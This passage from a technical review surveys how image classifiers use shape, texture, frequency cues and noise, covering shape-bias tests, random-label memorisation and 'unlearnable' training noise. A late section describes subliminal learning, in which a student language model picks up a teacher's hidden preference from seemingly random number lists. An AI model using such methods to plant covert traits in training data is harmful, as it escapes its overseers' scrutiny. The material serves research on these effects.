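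The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. Averaged over many ImageNet-trained CNNs, the top answer among all the labels matched the shape in 4% of conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. When the answers were restricted to the benchmark's classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. The formula above gives a shape bias of 16% for the first pair of averages and 40% for the second.

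Because shape bias is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues saw this in practice when they stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, which gradually damages a network. Shape bias on the conflict pictures rose while ordinary accuracy fell. On pictures that contained only one cue, the networks got worse at recognising shape and at recognising texture.

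These single-cue pictures come from a replacement benchmark by the same researchers. It has 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture scores one divided by the rank of the correct label in the network's full list, so a correct label in second place scores a half. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, but 0.77 on the conflict pictures. A score near 0.5 on the new benchmark means that the network recognises the chosen shapes and the chosen textures about equally well when each appears alone. The score doesn't predict which cue the network would follow if a picture's shape and texture indicated different classes, and it depends on which 20 classes the researchers chose.

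Published shape-bias scores are not always comparable. Most papers calculate one score from all the pictures pooled together, but *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), which tests a training schedule modelled on how human sight develops, calculates a score for each class and reports the median.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that when cues conflict, a network may favour one because it is prominent, even if the network doesn't need that cue to classify ordinary pictures. They instead damage one cue, leave the others as intact as possible, and measure how much accuracy remains.

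They took 50 photographs for each of 16 classes and altered them in four ways. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people classified the pictures under time limits similar to those of the 2018 study, but they chose from written class names and could also answer "not clear".

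The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer or network | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
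| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without most of the fine texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% when a 6 × 6 shuffle removed local shape. People also did worst on this shuffle, but they kept 76% of their accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

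The two ResNet-50 rows have the same design, but modern training, with stronger random changes to the pictures and a longer schedule, raised the figure for local shape from 28% to 62%. The ViT, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into patches and lets information pass between any two of them. Its figure of 64% is barely different from that of the ResNet-50 with modern training, although the ViT has often had a reputation for relying more on shape. The training recipe explains only part of the differences between models, since EfficientNet, a CNN, kept only 24%. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, came closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet kept slightly more.

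Part of the gain from modern training may come from familiarity with damaged pictures. Many training recipes blank out or mix regions of pictures, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles their shuffling. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that recipes that mix or mask pictures made the network better at recognising both shape and texture. Such a network may keep more accuracy after shuffling because it can use more cues.

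The scoring rule also affected the results. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5, so shuffling could lower the score just by making the network less confident. When the researchers instead took the class with the highest probability as the network's answer, the basic ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 27.6% to 36.1%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 64.7% to 74.8%. Removing local shape still lowered scores far more than removing any other cue.

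### Where local shape ends and texture begins

The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven because the two alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues scored the texture and shape left after each alteration, with an unaltered picture scoring 100%. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left all of the texture score and 18% of the shape score. So the network that kept 80% of its accuracy "without texture" still had about half the texture, while the one that kept 28% had lost most of the shape. The two scores measure different things, so they can't simply be used to correct for this difference. A stronger texture filter would probably have reduced accuracy more, but it would also have removed more shape. Gaussian blur, for example, reduces the texture score to 35% and the shape score to 66%.

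The choice of photographs also helped the network, because they were mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence, and confident answers are likely to stay the same when an image is somewhat damaged. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of 62% of accuracy remained when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Some of the larger loss in this test may be because telling apart 1,000 classes is harder than telling apart 16. Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy more than reducing texture did for 88% of the classes. The exceptions that depended least on local shape included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls.

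Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, and they say explicitly that a crowd of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use the word for repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and count the form of a part as local shape. If a network answers "bottle" because it finds pieces of bottles all over a conflict picture, it is relying on texture under the first definition and on local shape under the second.

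The suppression results do little to refute the 2018 claim that texture matters more than *global* shape. Weakening texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than the 3 × 3 shuffle did. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after that shuffle, so it probably left much of the global shape visible. Each piece of a 224-pixel picture is still about 75 pixels wide.

In the 6 × 6 version, the pieces are about 37 pixels wide. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that can use only windows of limited size. With windows of 33 × 33 pixels, the network's top five answers included the correct label for 86.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small pieces therefore contain enough information for good accuracy, and most of it remains after shuffling. The suppression test doesn't show whether an ordinary ResNet-50 fails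 on shuffled pictures because it depends on how neighbouring pieces fit together or because the false edges between pieces interfere with its predictions.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Removing a cue doesn't require a second class to conflict with it, so the suppression test also works on pictures that have no obvious "shape of one class, texture of another". Burgert and colleagues applied it to five sets of photographs, five sets of medical images and five sets of aerial and satellite images, using a ResNet-50 for each. These sets have different numbers of classes, so the researchers subtracted the accuracy that guessing would give:

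relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With ten classes, for example, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.5.

Disrupting shape reduced accuracy most on photographs, while reducing texture or removing colour had little effect. Medical networks depended more on colour, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions, although results differed considerably across the five medical datasets. Reducing texture lowered accuracy moderately on PathMNIST, the tissue images in which Mouton and colleagues had found noise-like signals, and hardly at all on images of retinas. Satellite networks depended most on texture and also lost accuracy without colour, probably because a field or a housing estate has a characteristic surface but no fixed outline.

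Most of the photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since photograph networks that started from random weights were more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture than the pretrained ones. Even so, networks of the same design rely on different cues when their training pictures differ, so a result on ImageNet is a poor guide to which cues a network trained on tissue slides relies on.

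### Filtering by spatial frequency

Texture and shape are hard to separate partly because no formula defines them, but spatial frequency does have a formula. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns that alternate between light and dark at regular intervals. The frequency of a wave is the number of light–dark cycles that fit across the picture. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, a wave with one cycle changes gradually from side to side, and a wave with 16 cycles alternates at every pixel. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of light and colour, while high frequencies carry fine texture and the sharpness of edges. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and removes the rest, and a high-pass filter does the reverse.

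Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used such filters to test whether CNNs learn what objects look like or only statistics that the training and test pictures share. They chose a low-pass filter that keeps roughly 37% of the waves in a CIFAR-10 picture, so that people can still easily recognise the object. A 200-layer ResNet with ordinary training had an error rate of 5.22% on unfiltered test pictures and 23.37% on filtered ones. A similar 92-layer network had error rates of 5.54% and 25.75%, so depth made little difference.

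In the reverse experiment, the 200-layer network learned from filtered pictures only, and its error was 7.07% on filtered test pictures and 6.35% on ordinary ones. A network can therefore classify these pictures almost as well without the high frequencies, but it comes to depend on them if they are present in training. The results are weaker evidence than Jo and Bengio thought for their claim that CNNs learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. A network that recognises ears by their sharp edges would also fail when a filter softens them. Training on a mixture of filtered and ordinary pictures also brought the error on low-pass pictures down to 7.25%.

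Abello (2021), in *Dissecting the High Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes the same result as a bias towards high frequencies. *High frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, an article on the website AIhub (2020), argues that networks have no inherent tendency to pick up high frequencies, but that ordinary training does not favour learning low frequencies alone, so networks may learn a mixture of both.

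In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a network on ImageNet pictures that they had passed through a severe high-pass filter. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, and the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to make the remaining detail visible. The network was still right more than 50% of the time, in a task with 1,000 classes. At the other extreme, a network that saw only blobs of colour was right more than 30% of the time.

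The network that scored 50% had only fine detail to learn from, so its score shows that fine detail contains useful features that a network can learn, but not how much a network trained on ordinary pictures uses them. In another of their experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with a milder low-pass filter, which keeps only about 4% of the waves, scored 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for one trained on unfiltered pictures. Coarse and fine content evidently carry much of the same information about the label.

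Yin and colleagues also measured which frequencies disturb a network that has already been trained. They add one wave at a time to a test picture:

x′ = x + r·v·U

where x is the picture, U is a single wave pattern scaled to ℓ2 length 1, v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They do this for many pictures, record the error rate for that wave, and repeat the procedure for every frequency and direction. The error rates form a square map, with the slowest waves in the centre and the fastest at the edges.

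The waves added to CIFAR-10 images have an ℓ2 norm of 4, eight times the usual budget of 0.5, so people can see them. A network with standard training made many errors on these images except when the waves had the lowest frequencies, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed a similar pattern of errors. Adversarial training and training with random noise both reduce errors at high frequencies but increase them at the lowest.

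Such a map shows how sensitive a network is to each frequency, not how much it relies on it. Natural pictures contain much less high-frequency content than low, so a wave of fixed strength is a relatively larger disturbance at the edge of the map than near its centre. A network may also react to a frequency that doesn't improve its accuracy. A better map doesn't guarantee better results on real damage either. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same average mix of frequencies as fog. The network then resisted low-frequency waves better, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

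*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) lists several other frequency tests, including removing single frequencies and measuring how much of one wave pattern must be added to a picture before the network's answer changes. These tests measure slightly different things, so they can rank two networks differently without contradicting each other.

### Vision-language models

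Most of the networks tested above return one label from a fixed list. Vision-language models instead answer questions about pictures, using a vision encoder to process the picture and a language model to produce the answer. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the 2018 conflict pictures to a range of these models. When the models chose from a list of classes, their shape bias was between 52.9% and 73.8%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 and 96% for people. CLIP, the vision encoder in many of them, scored about 60% by itself. Rewording the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy.

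*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that classifiers trained with language guidance also relied much more on shape than standard networks, which mostly followed texture. The test used conflict pictures made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) extended the conflict test to seven pairs or triples of cues and used newer models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. One kind of picture combines the low frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another. People named the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. The Gemma models leaned towards high frequencies, while the InternVL models and most of the Qwen3.5 models leaned towards low ones. Which object a person sees depends on the picture's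 size and the viewing distance, so the human figure is not a fixed standard.

Another test combined the strengths of the waves that make up one picture with the positions of the waves in another. Every model followed the positions at least 98.7% of the time, and people did so 97.4% of the time. The positions determine where edges fall, while the strengths are the kind of overall statistic that Jo and Bengio suspected CNNs of using. So these models, at least, do not classify by such statistics when the edges indicate a different object.

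Larger models relied less on written words. When the name of one object was printed over a picture of another, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object 29.4% of the time, and the largest chose it 96.5% of the time. Most other preferences changed little with model size.

Prompts could switch a model between the text and the object almost completely, but they worked poorly on frequencies. Asking for the low-frequency object raised its share to at most 67.5% in the four models the researchers tried to steer. They then trained a small set of extra inputs for the vision encoder in two of these models, leaving the models themselves unchanged, and the share rose to about 99%. Both models could therefore extract the low-frequency object from nearly every picture, although they often named the other one. A conflict test measures which cue determines the answer to one particular question,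 so a low score for a cue doesn't mean the network can't use it.

### One network in all three tests

Researchers have run all three kinds of test on ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training. They used separately trained copies, so small differences in the results mean little, but the broad results should apply to the same sort of network.

The network's shape bias of 22.1% means that when an image's outline and surface pattern disagree, and the answer matches one of them, it matches the surface pattern nearly four times in five. When a filter smooths the surfaces, the network still keeps about 80% of its accuracy on easy photographs and about 62% across all the ImageNet classes. Texture, in the narrow sense of fine, repeated detail, therefore helps this network but isn't essential. Removing colour loses it only 8% of its accuracy.

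The 6 × 6 shuffle damages the network's performance most, leaving 28%, or 36% under more lenient scoring. The simplest explanation that fits both results is that the network recognises objects from details of moderate size, such as an eye with the fur around it. Style transfer copies many such details into the "texture", while shuffling cuts through them and separates them from their neighbours.

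The frequency map is better evidence that noise or compression will cause errors than that the network depends on patterns too fine for people to notice. The map shows that adding a wave at any but the lowest frequencies causes many errors. But the network still classified most pictures correctly after the bilateral filter removed about half of their high-frequency energy, and sharp edges, which people do see, consist partly of high frequencies.

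A ResNet-50 trained only on the lowest-frequency 4% of the waves that make up each picture, which leaves out fine detail, was 5.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard network on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It was more accurate on blurred pictures, with 58.0% against 50.2% for defocus blur, but much less accurate on pictures with fog, with 40.3% against 57.2%.

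## Testing whether a network has learned noise

Researchers mostly test for noise by adding it to the training data, so that they know exactly what there is to learn, whereas filters and shuffles remove a cue from a picture. To test for sample noise, which predicts nothing on new data, they give training pictures wrong labels and check whether the network reproduces them. To test for noise-like signals, which look like static but do predict the label, they add a different faint pattern to each class of pictures and check whether the network learns the pattern instead of the objects.

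### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes. One picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and another "ship", and each picture kept its label throughout training. Nothing in the pictures predicts these labels, so a network can only get them right by memorising them.

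A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, learned 100% of the random labels on its training pictures but scored 9.78% on the test set, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training pictures and scored 85.75% on the test set. The researchers used the same settings for both, and training on the random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks also memorised labels for pictures made of random pixels, and did so sooner than for photographs, perhaps because random pictures differ more from one another.

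The networks therefore have enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. The small Inception has about 1.65 million weights, or 33 for each of the 50,000 pictures. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in principle, a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n pictures made up of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights. This capacity to memorise was a problem for the usual theory of why classifiers work on new data. One of the theory's measures, Rademacher complexity, is the best average agreement that a family of classifiers can reach with random labels of +1 and −1. If the family can match any labels, the measure is close to its maximum of 1, and the theory gives no guarantee about errors on new pictures.

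A network that can memorise everything doesn't necessarily do so when the data also contain real patterns. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary practice, only some of the pictures got random labels. The networks still learned every label, right or wrong, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had learned the real patterns and memorised the exceptions. For networks trained until they make no errors on their training data, this partly supports the strongest claim, that networks use every pattern in that data. These networks learned all the wrong labels, but they may not have used every coincidence in the pictures, because one is enough to single out a mislabelled picture.

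Memorising random labels may also teach a network something about the pictures. The 2020 paper *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* reports experiments in which a network first learned random labels for some CIFAR-10 pictures and then trained on different pictures. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, but sometimes it hurt because the network's later layers had become specialised.

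### Regular patterns come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks memorise real data in the same way as noise. They trained a network for one pass through MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from each of 100 different sets of starting weights. The network got many of the same digits right and many of the same digits wrong in nearly every run, so it must have been using patterns that some digits fit better than others. When the researchers replaced the digits with random pixels, the pictures differed in difficulty by no more than chance would produce.

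The researchers then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training pictures in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had learned most of its training labels, then fell as it memorised the wrong ones. Adding training data also increased training time much more when the data contained noise, because the network has to memorise each noisy example, whereas a new picture of a real digit mostly repeats patterns it has already learned.

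Arpit and colleagues found that some training methods slow down memorising with little effect on learning from real data. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step, worked best, especially when combined with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues had found that networks could learn most random labels even with such methods. The two results are compatible because a method can slow memorising without preventing it.

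Anyone training a classifier can test whether it has learned noise by changing a few percent of the training labels at random and counting, after each pass through the data, how many of the changed labels the network reproduces. No real pattern predicts these labels, so a count well above chance means the network has begun to memorise.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how often a tiny change to a held-out picture, at most 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 255, changed the network's answer. This happened more often in networks trained on noisier data, and much more often as a network went from learning real patterns to learning wrong labels.

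### How wrong labels make a network fragile

Nakkiran's task is simple enough to show why memorising has this effect. The network must tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. The random variation moves each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 0.1 from +1 (white) or −1 (black). One good rule is to add up the values and answer "white" if the total is positive. Every value in a white image is at least 0.9, so lowering every value by less than 0.9 can't make the total negative.

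Nakkiran's network, a ResNet-18, had probably learned something close to this rule after its first pass through the data, when it was still robust. But about 1,000 training images have wrong labels, which don't fit the rule. To reach 99.9% accuracy, the network has to classify about 500 white images as black. These differ from the other white images only in their random variation, so no value differs by more than 0.2 between any two white images. The network's output therefore has to change from "white" to "black" over a distance of at most 0.2 per value, while the simple rule can spread the same change over a distance of about 2. This requires a high Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes.

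This steepness does harm mainly because it also affects images the network hasn't memorised. The network can recognise a memorised image only by its particular pattern of random variation, and an attacker can add a faint copy of that pattern to any other image. Suppose the network measures the match between two images by multiplying their random variations value by value and adding up the results. A memorised image has a match of about 10 with itself, while unrelated images typically have a match within 0.2 of zero. Changing each value of an unrelated image by 0.01, always in the direction of the memorised pattern, raises its match with the memorised image to about 1.5. A real network computes something more complicated, but this illustrates how a change of 0.01 can be enough to flip the answer on almost every test image.

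The effect needs both random variation in the pixels and wrong labels. Without the variation, all white images would be identical and no network could give them different labels. If every label were correct, the simple rule would already fit the training set. Photographs are usually much further apart than these images, so one wrong label does not force such a steep change. But Arpit and colleagues saw sensitivity to tiny changes rise on CIFAR-10 as networks learned wrong labels, so the mechanism probably isn't confined to toy data.

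### Planting a signal in the training pictures

A noise-like signal does predict the label, so wrong labels are no help in testing for it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, left all the labels correct and added faint noise to the pictures. They wanted to let people post photographs online that would be useless for training a classifier. Their method reverses an adversarial attack by looking for changes that make the correct label easier to predict:

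min over θ of E[min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, and δ is the noise added to the picture x. The software adjusts the weights for a few steps, then uses PGD to change the noise so that the loss falls further, and repeats this until the network makes few errors. The noise alone then brings the loss close to zero, so learning about the objects would barely lower the loss of a new network trained on the altered pictures.

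The noise came in two versions. Class-wise noise adds the same pattern to every picture in a class, and sample-wise noise gives each picture its own pattern. On CIFAR-10, the noise could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. A new ResNet-18 scored 16.42% on ordinary test pictures after training on pictures with class-wise noise, 19.93% after training on pictures with sample-wise noise, and 94.95% after training on the originals. Class-wise noise made with a ResNet-18 also lowered the accuracy of three other network designs to between 13% and 17%. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, with a limit of 16/255, class-wise noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%.

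The class-wise pattern would also predict the label of any new picture altered in the same way, and the network does badly on the test pictures only because they don't contain the pattern. Sample-wise noise has no such obvious link with the label. Huang and colleagues think it works because a picture with almost no loss has almost no influence on the weights.

Researchers can estimate how little a network learns from altered pictures by training it on a mix of altered and clean ones. With class-wise noise in 80% of the training pictures, a ResNet-18 scored 87.23%. Training on only the clean 20% gave 84.30%, so the altered pictures added only about three points. When the researchers altered only the bird pictures, the network misclassified almost all birds in the test set but did about as well as before on the other classes. In a face-recognition test, they altered the photographs of 50 people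 out of 10,575. The network recognised those 50 in clean photographs 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time.

The drop in accuracy is good evidence for the weakest claim, that networks use some patterns people cannot see. It is also evidence against the claim that they use every pattern that would lower the loss. The objects are still visible in every altered picture, but the network makes little use of them once learning the noise has brought the loss close to zero.

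However, low test accuracy doesn't prove that the network learned nothing about the objects. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) found that networks trained on such data often contain features that work on clean pictures, even though their answers are poor. Test accuracy also depends on when training stops. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023), a ResNet-18's test accuracy began to fall after its third pass through the altered data, just as its training accuracy rose sharply. Huang and colleagues found that class-wise patterns of random noise also did most of their damage late in training, and that stopping at about the 15th pass avoided it.

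### Adversarial training on altered pictures

Adversarial training makes small patterns unreliable, so it should make a network rely on the objects instead. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, using CIFAR-10 with several kinds of planted noise. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both the planted noise and the adversarial training.

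| Change to the training pictures | Standard training | Training with added random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| A random pattern for each class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |
| Towards a wrong class, separately for each picture | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Towards a wrong class, same pattern for the whole class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| Towards the right class, separately for each picture | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
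| Towards the right class, same pattern for the whole class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |

The random patterns took six seconds to make and didn't require a trained network, yet they reduced the accuracy of standard training to chance. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to about 85% in every case. That matches adversarial training's accuracy on clean pictures but is about nine points below standard training's. Adding random noise during training helped much less, because random changes rarely cancel the planted pattern.

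Tao and colleagues also prove why this should work. If every altered picture x̂ is within ε of its original x, then the original is also within ε of the altered picture. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss anywhere in that range, and the loss on the original can't be higher than this. On average, therefore,

E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̂ + δ), y)]

The guarantee is useful only if the network achieves a low worst-case loss, and it doesn't apply if the training budget is smaller than the planted noise. In practice, budgets smaller than the noise often worked better. Against planted noise with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 for class-wide patterns computed from a network, 0.25 for changes made separately for each picture, and 0.1 for random patterns.

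A simple model with one strong feature and many weak ones shows two ways in which adversarial training can help. If the planted noise makes the weak features point to the wrong class, the best robust classifier gives them no weight. If the noise makes them look more useful than they are, the best robust classifier still uses them but gives them less weight. The noise misleads standard training in both cases, and more so when the weak features point to the wrong class.

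In the experiments with an ℓ2 budget, the random patterns misled the other network designs but not DenseNet-121, even though it had no defence against them. The patterns identified the class perfectly in its training data, so this is further evidence that a network doesn't necessarily depend on every useful pattern available to it.

### How well the planted noise holds up

Huang and colleagues had already found that adversarial training reached about 85% accuracy on their altered pictures. When they made the noise three times as strong, at 24/255, but kept the training budget at 8/255, accuracy fell to 79%. Later researchers designed noise with adversarial training in mind. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise that lowers the loss of adversarial training, so that a network learns less from the pictures even with this method. With the noise proposed in *Towards Provably Unlearnable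 Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training reached only 74.5%, 21.5 points less than training on the original pictures. Part of that gap may be the accuracy normally lost to adversarial training, which was about nine points in the experiments by Tao and colleagues.

Most of these experiments used networks that started from random weights. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that earlier kinds of planted noise are much less effective against networks pretrained on other images, especially if some layers stay fixed during the new training. A pretrained network already has features for recognising objects, so it relies less on the noise. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found the same weakness and proposed noise that also works on pretrained networks. Whether a network learns a planted pattern therefore depends on what it has already learned, as well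 as on its design and training method.

### Traces nobody planted

Ordinary photographs also contain traces unrelated to the objects in them. Every camera model processes light a little differently, and JPEG compression discards some fine detail. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in CLIP and other image encoders. These networks turn a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. They found that the similarity of two lists depends on how the pictures were compressed and which camera took them, as well as on what they show. A search for pictures like a given one can therefore favour those with the same compression settings.

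A picture can also carry traces of the collection it comes from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) describes a test with three large collections of web pictures, YFCC, CC and DataComp, which are so varied that a person would find it hard to tell which one a picture belongs to. A network trained to do this identified the right collection for 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33% for guessing. It hadn't seen those pictures in training, so it can't have been using sample noise. In another version, only the final linear layer was trained on the collection names, and accuracy still reached about 78%. The earlier layers must have picked up much of the information without any training on those names.

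These results don't by themselves show which trace the network used. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes a test that removes all but one kind of information from the pictures, trains a new network on what remains, and compares its accuracy with the 82.0% reached on the full pictures. A depth map, for example, keeps the layout of a scene but no texture. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) attributes the signal to low-level cues left by differences in image resolution, not to what the pictures show. Networks of very different designs also mixed up the collections in similar ways, as they would if they all used the same trace.

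The weakest claim therefore also holds for patterns that nobody planted. But a network that can identify a picture's source might not use that information to recognise objects. The trace becomes a shortcut for an object classifier if it is linked to the label, for example if most of the cat pictures come from one collection and most of the dog pictures from another. One could test for this by saving the same test pictures at several resolutions and compression settings and checking whether the classifier's predictions change.

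### Subliminal learning

Language models can pick up hidden signals from text as well. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
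3. Train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, although it has seen only numbers. The same effect occurs in image classifiers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher that learns to read handwritten digits but also has extra outputs unrelated to that task. The student learns to copy the extra outputs on pictures of random noise, and it picks up some of the teacher's ability to read digits without seeing a digit or a label.

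In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that if two networks start with the same weights, a small step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The student can therefore also pick up behaviour unrelated to the outputs it is copying. Two networks with different starting weights may produce similar numbers in unrelated ways, so a student that copies the teacher's outputs won't necessarily pick up its other behaviour.

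*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared start. The researchers worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small language models, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control, and the median gain among those students.

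| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo (a different design) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is therefore far stronger when the teacher and student are the same model, but some of it remains when their designs differ. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, instead of from finished lists of numbers, being the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage.

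Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition whose size depends on a setting called the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but neither transferred when they trained all the weights. The prompt also mattered. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the standing instructions from its training and 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The title of their paper probably overstates the result, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights. The learning rate could also explain some of the failures, since a rate that suits one rank may be wrong for another.

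The numbers look random, but they contain a signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers across the lists removed most of the effect in larger models, so the order of the numbers must matter more in those models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the signal is mostly in a few places where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers.

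Subliminal learning is good evidence for the weakest claim in language models, because the students used patterns that people cannot see. But their preference for an animal was a side effect of learning to predict numbers, and it did nothing to lower their loss. The students also didn't pick up everything the teachers could have passed on. In tests by Nief and colleagues, a preference for dolphins did not transfer between Qwen models, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

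## Finding useful features that a network leaves unused

The relabelling test and the planted patterns reveal features that networks use. To test whether networks use all useful features, researchers need to look for one that a network can learn but that doesn't affect its answers. Such a feature is easiest to find in artificial data, where the researchers put in every useful feature themselves.

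### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built such data to study simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In one of their datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The first number is a simple but imperfect feature. In 90% of the examples, it lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a threshold at zero separates the classes. In the other 10%, it is a random value between −0.1 and 0.1. The threshold classifies only half of these correctly, by chance, so its accuracy is limited to 95%.

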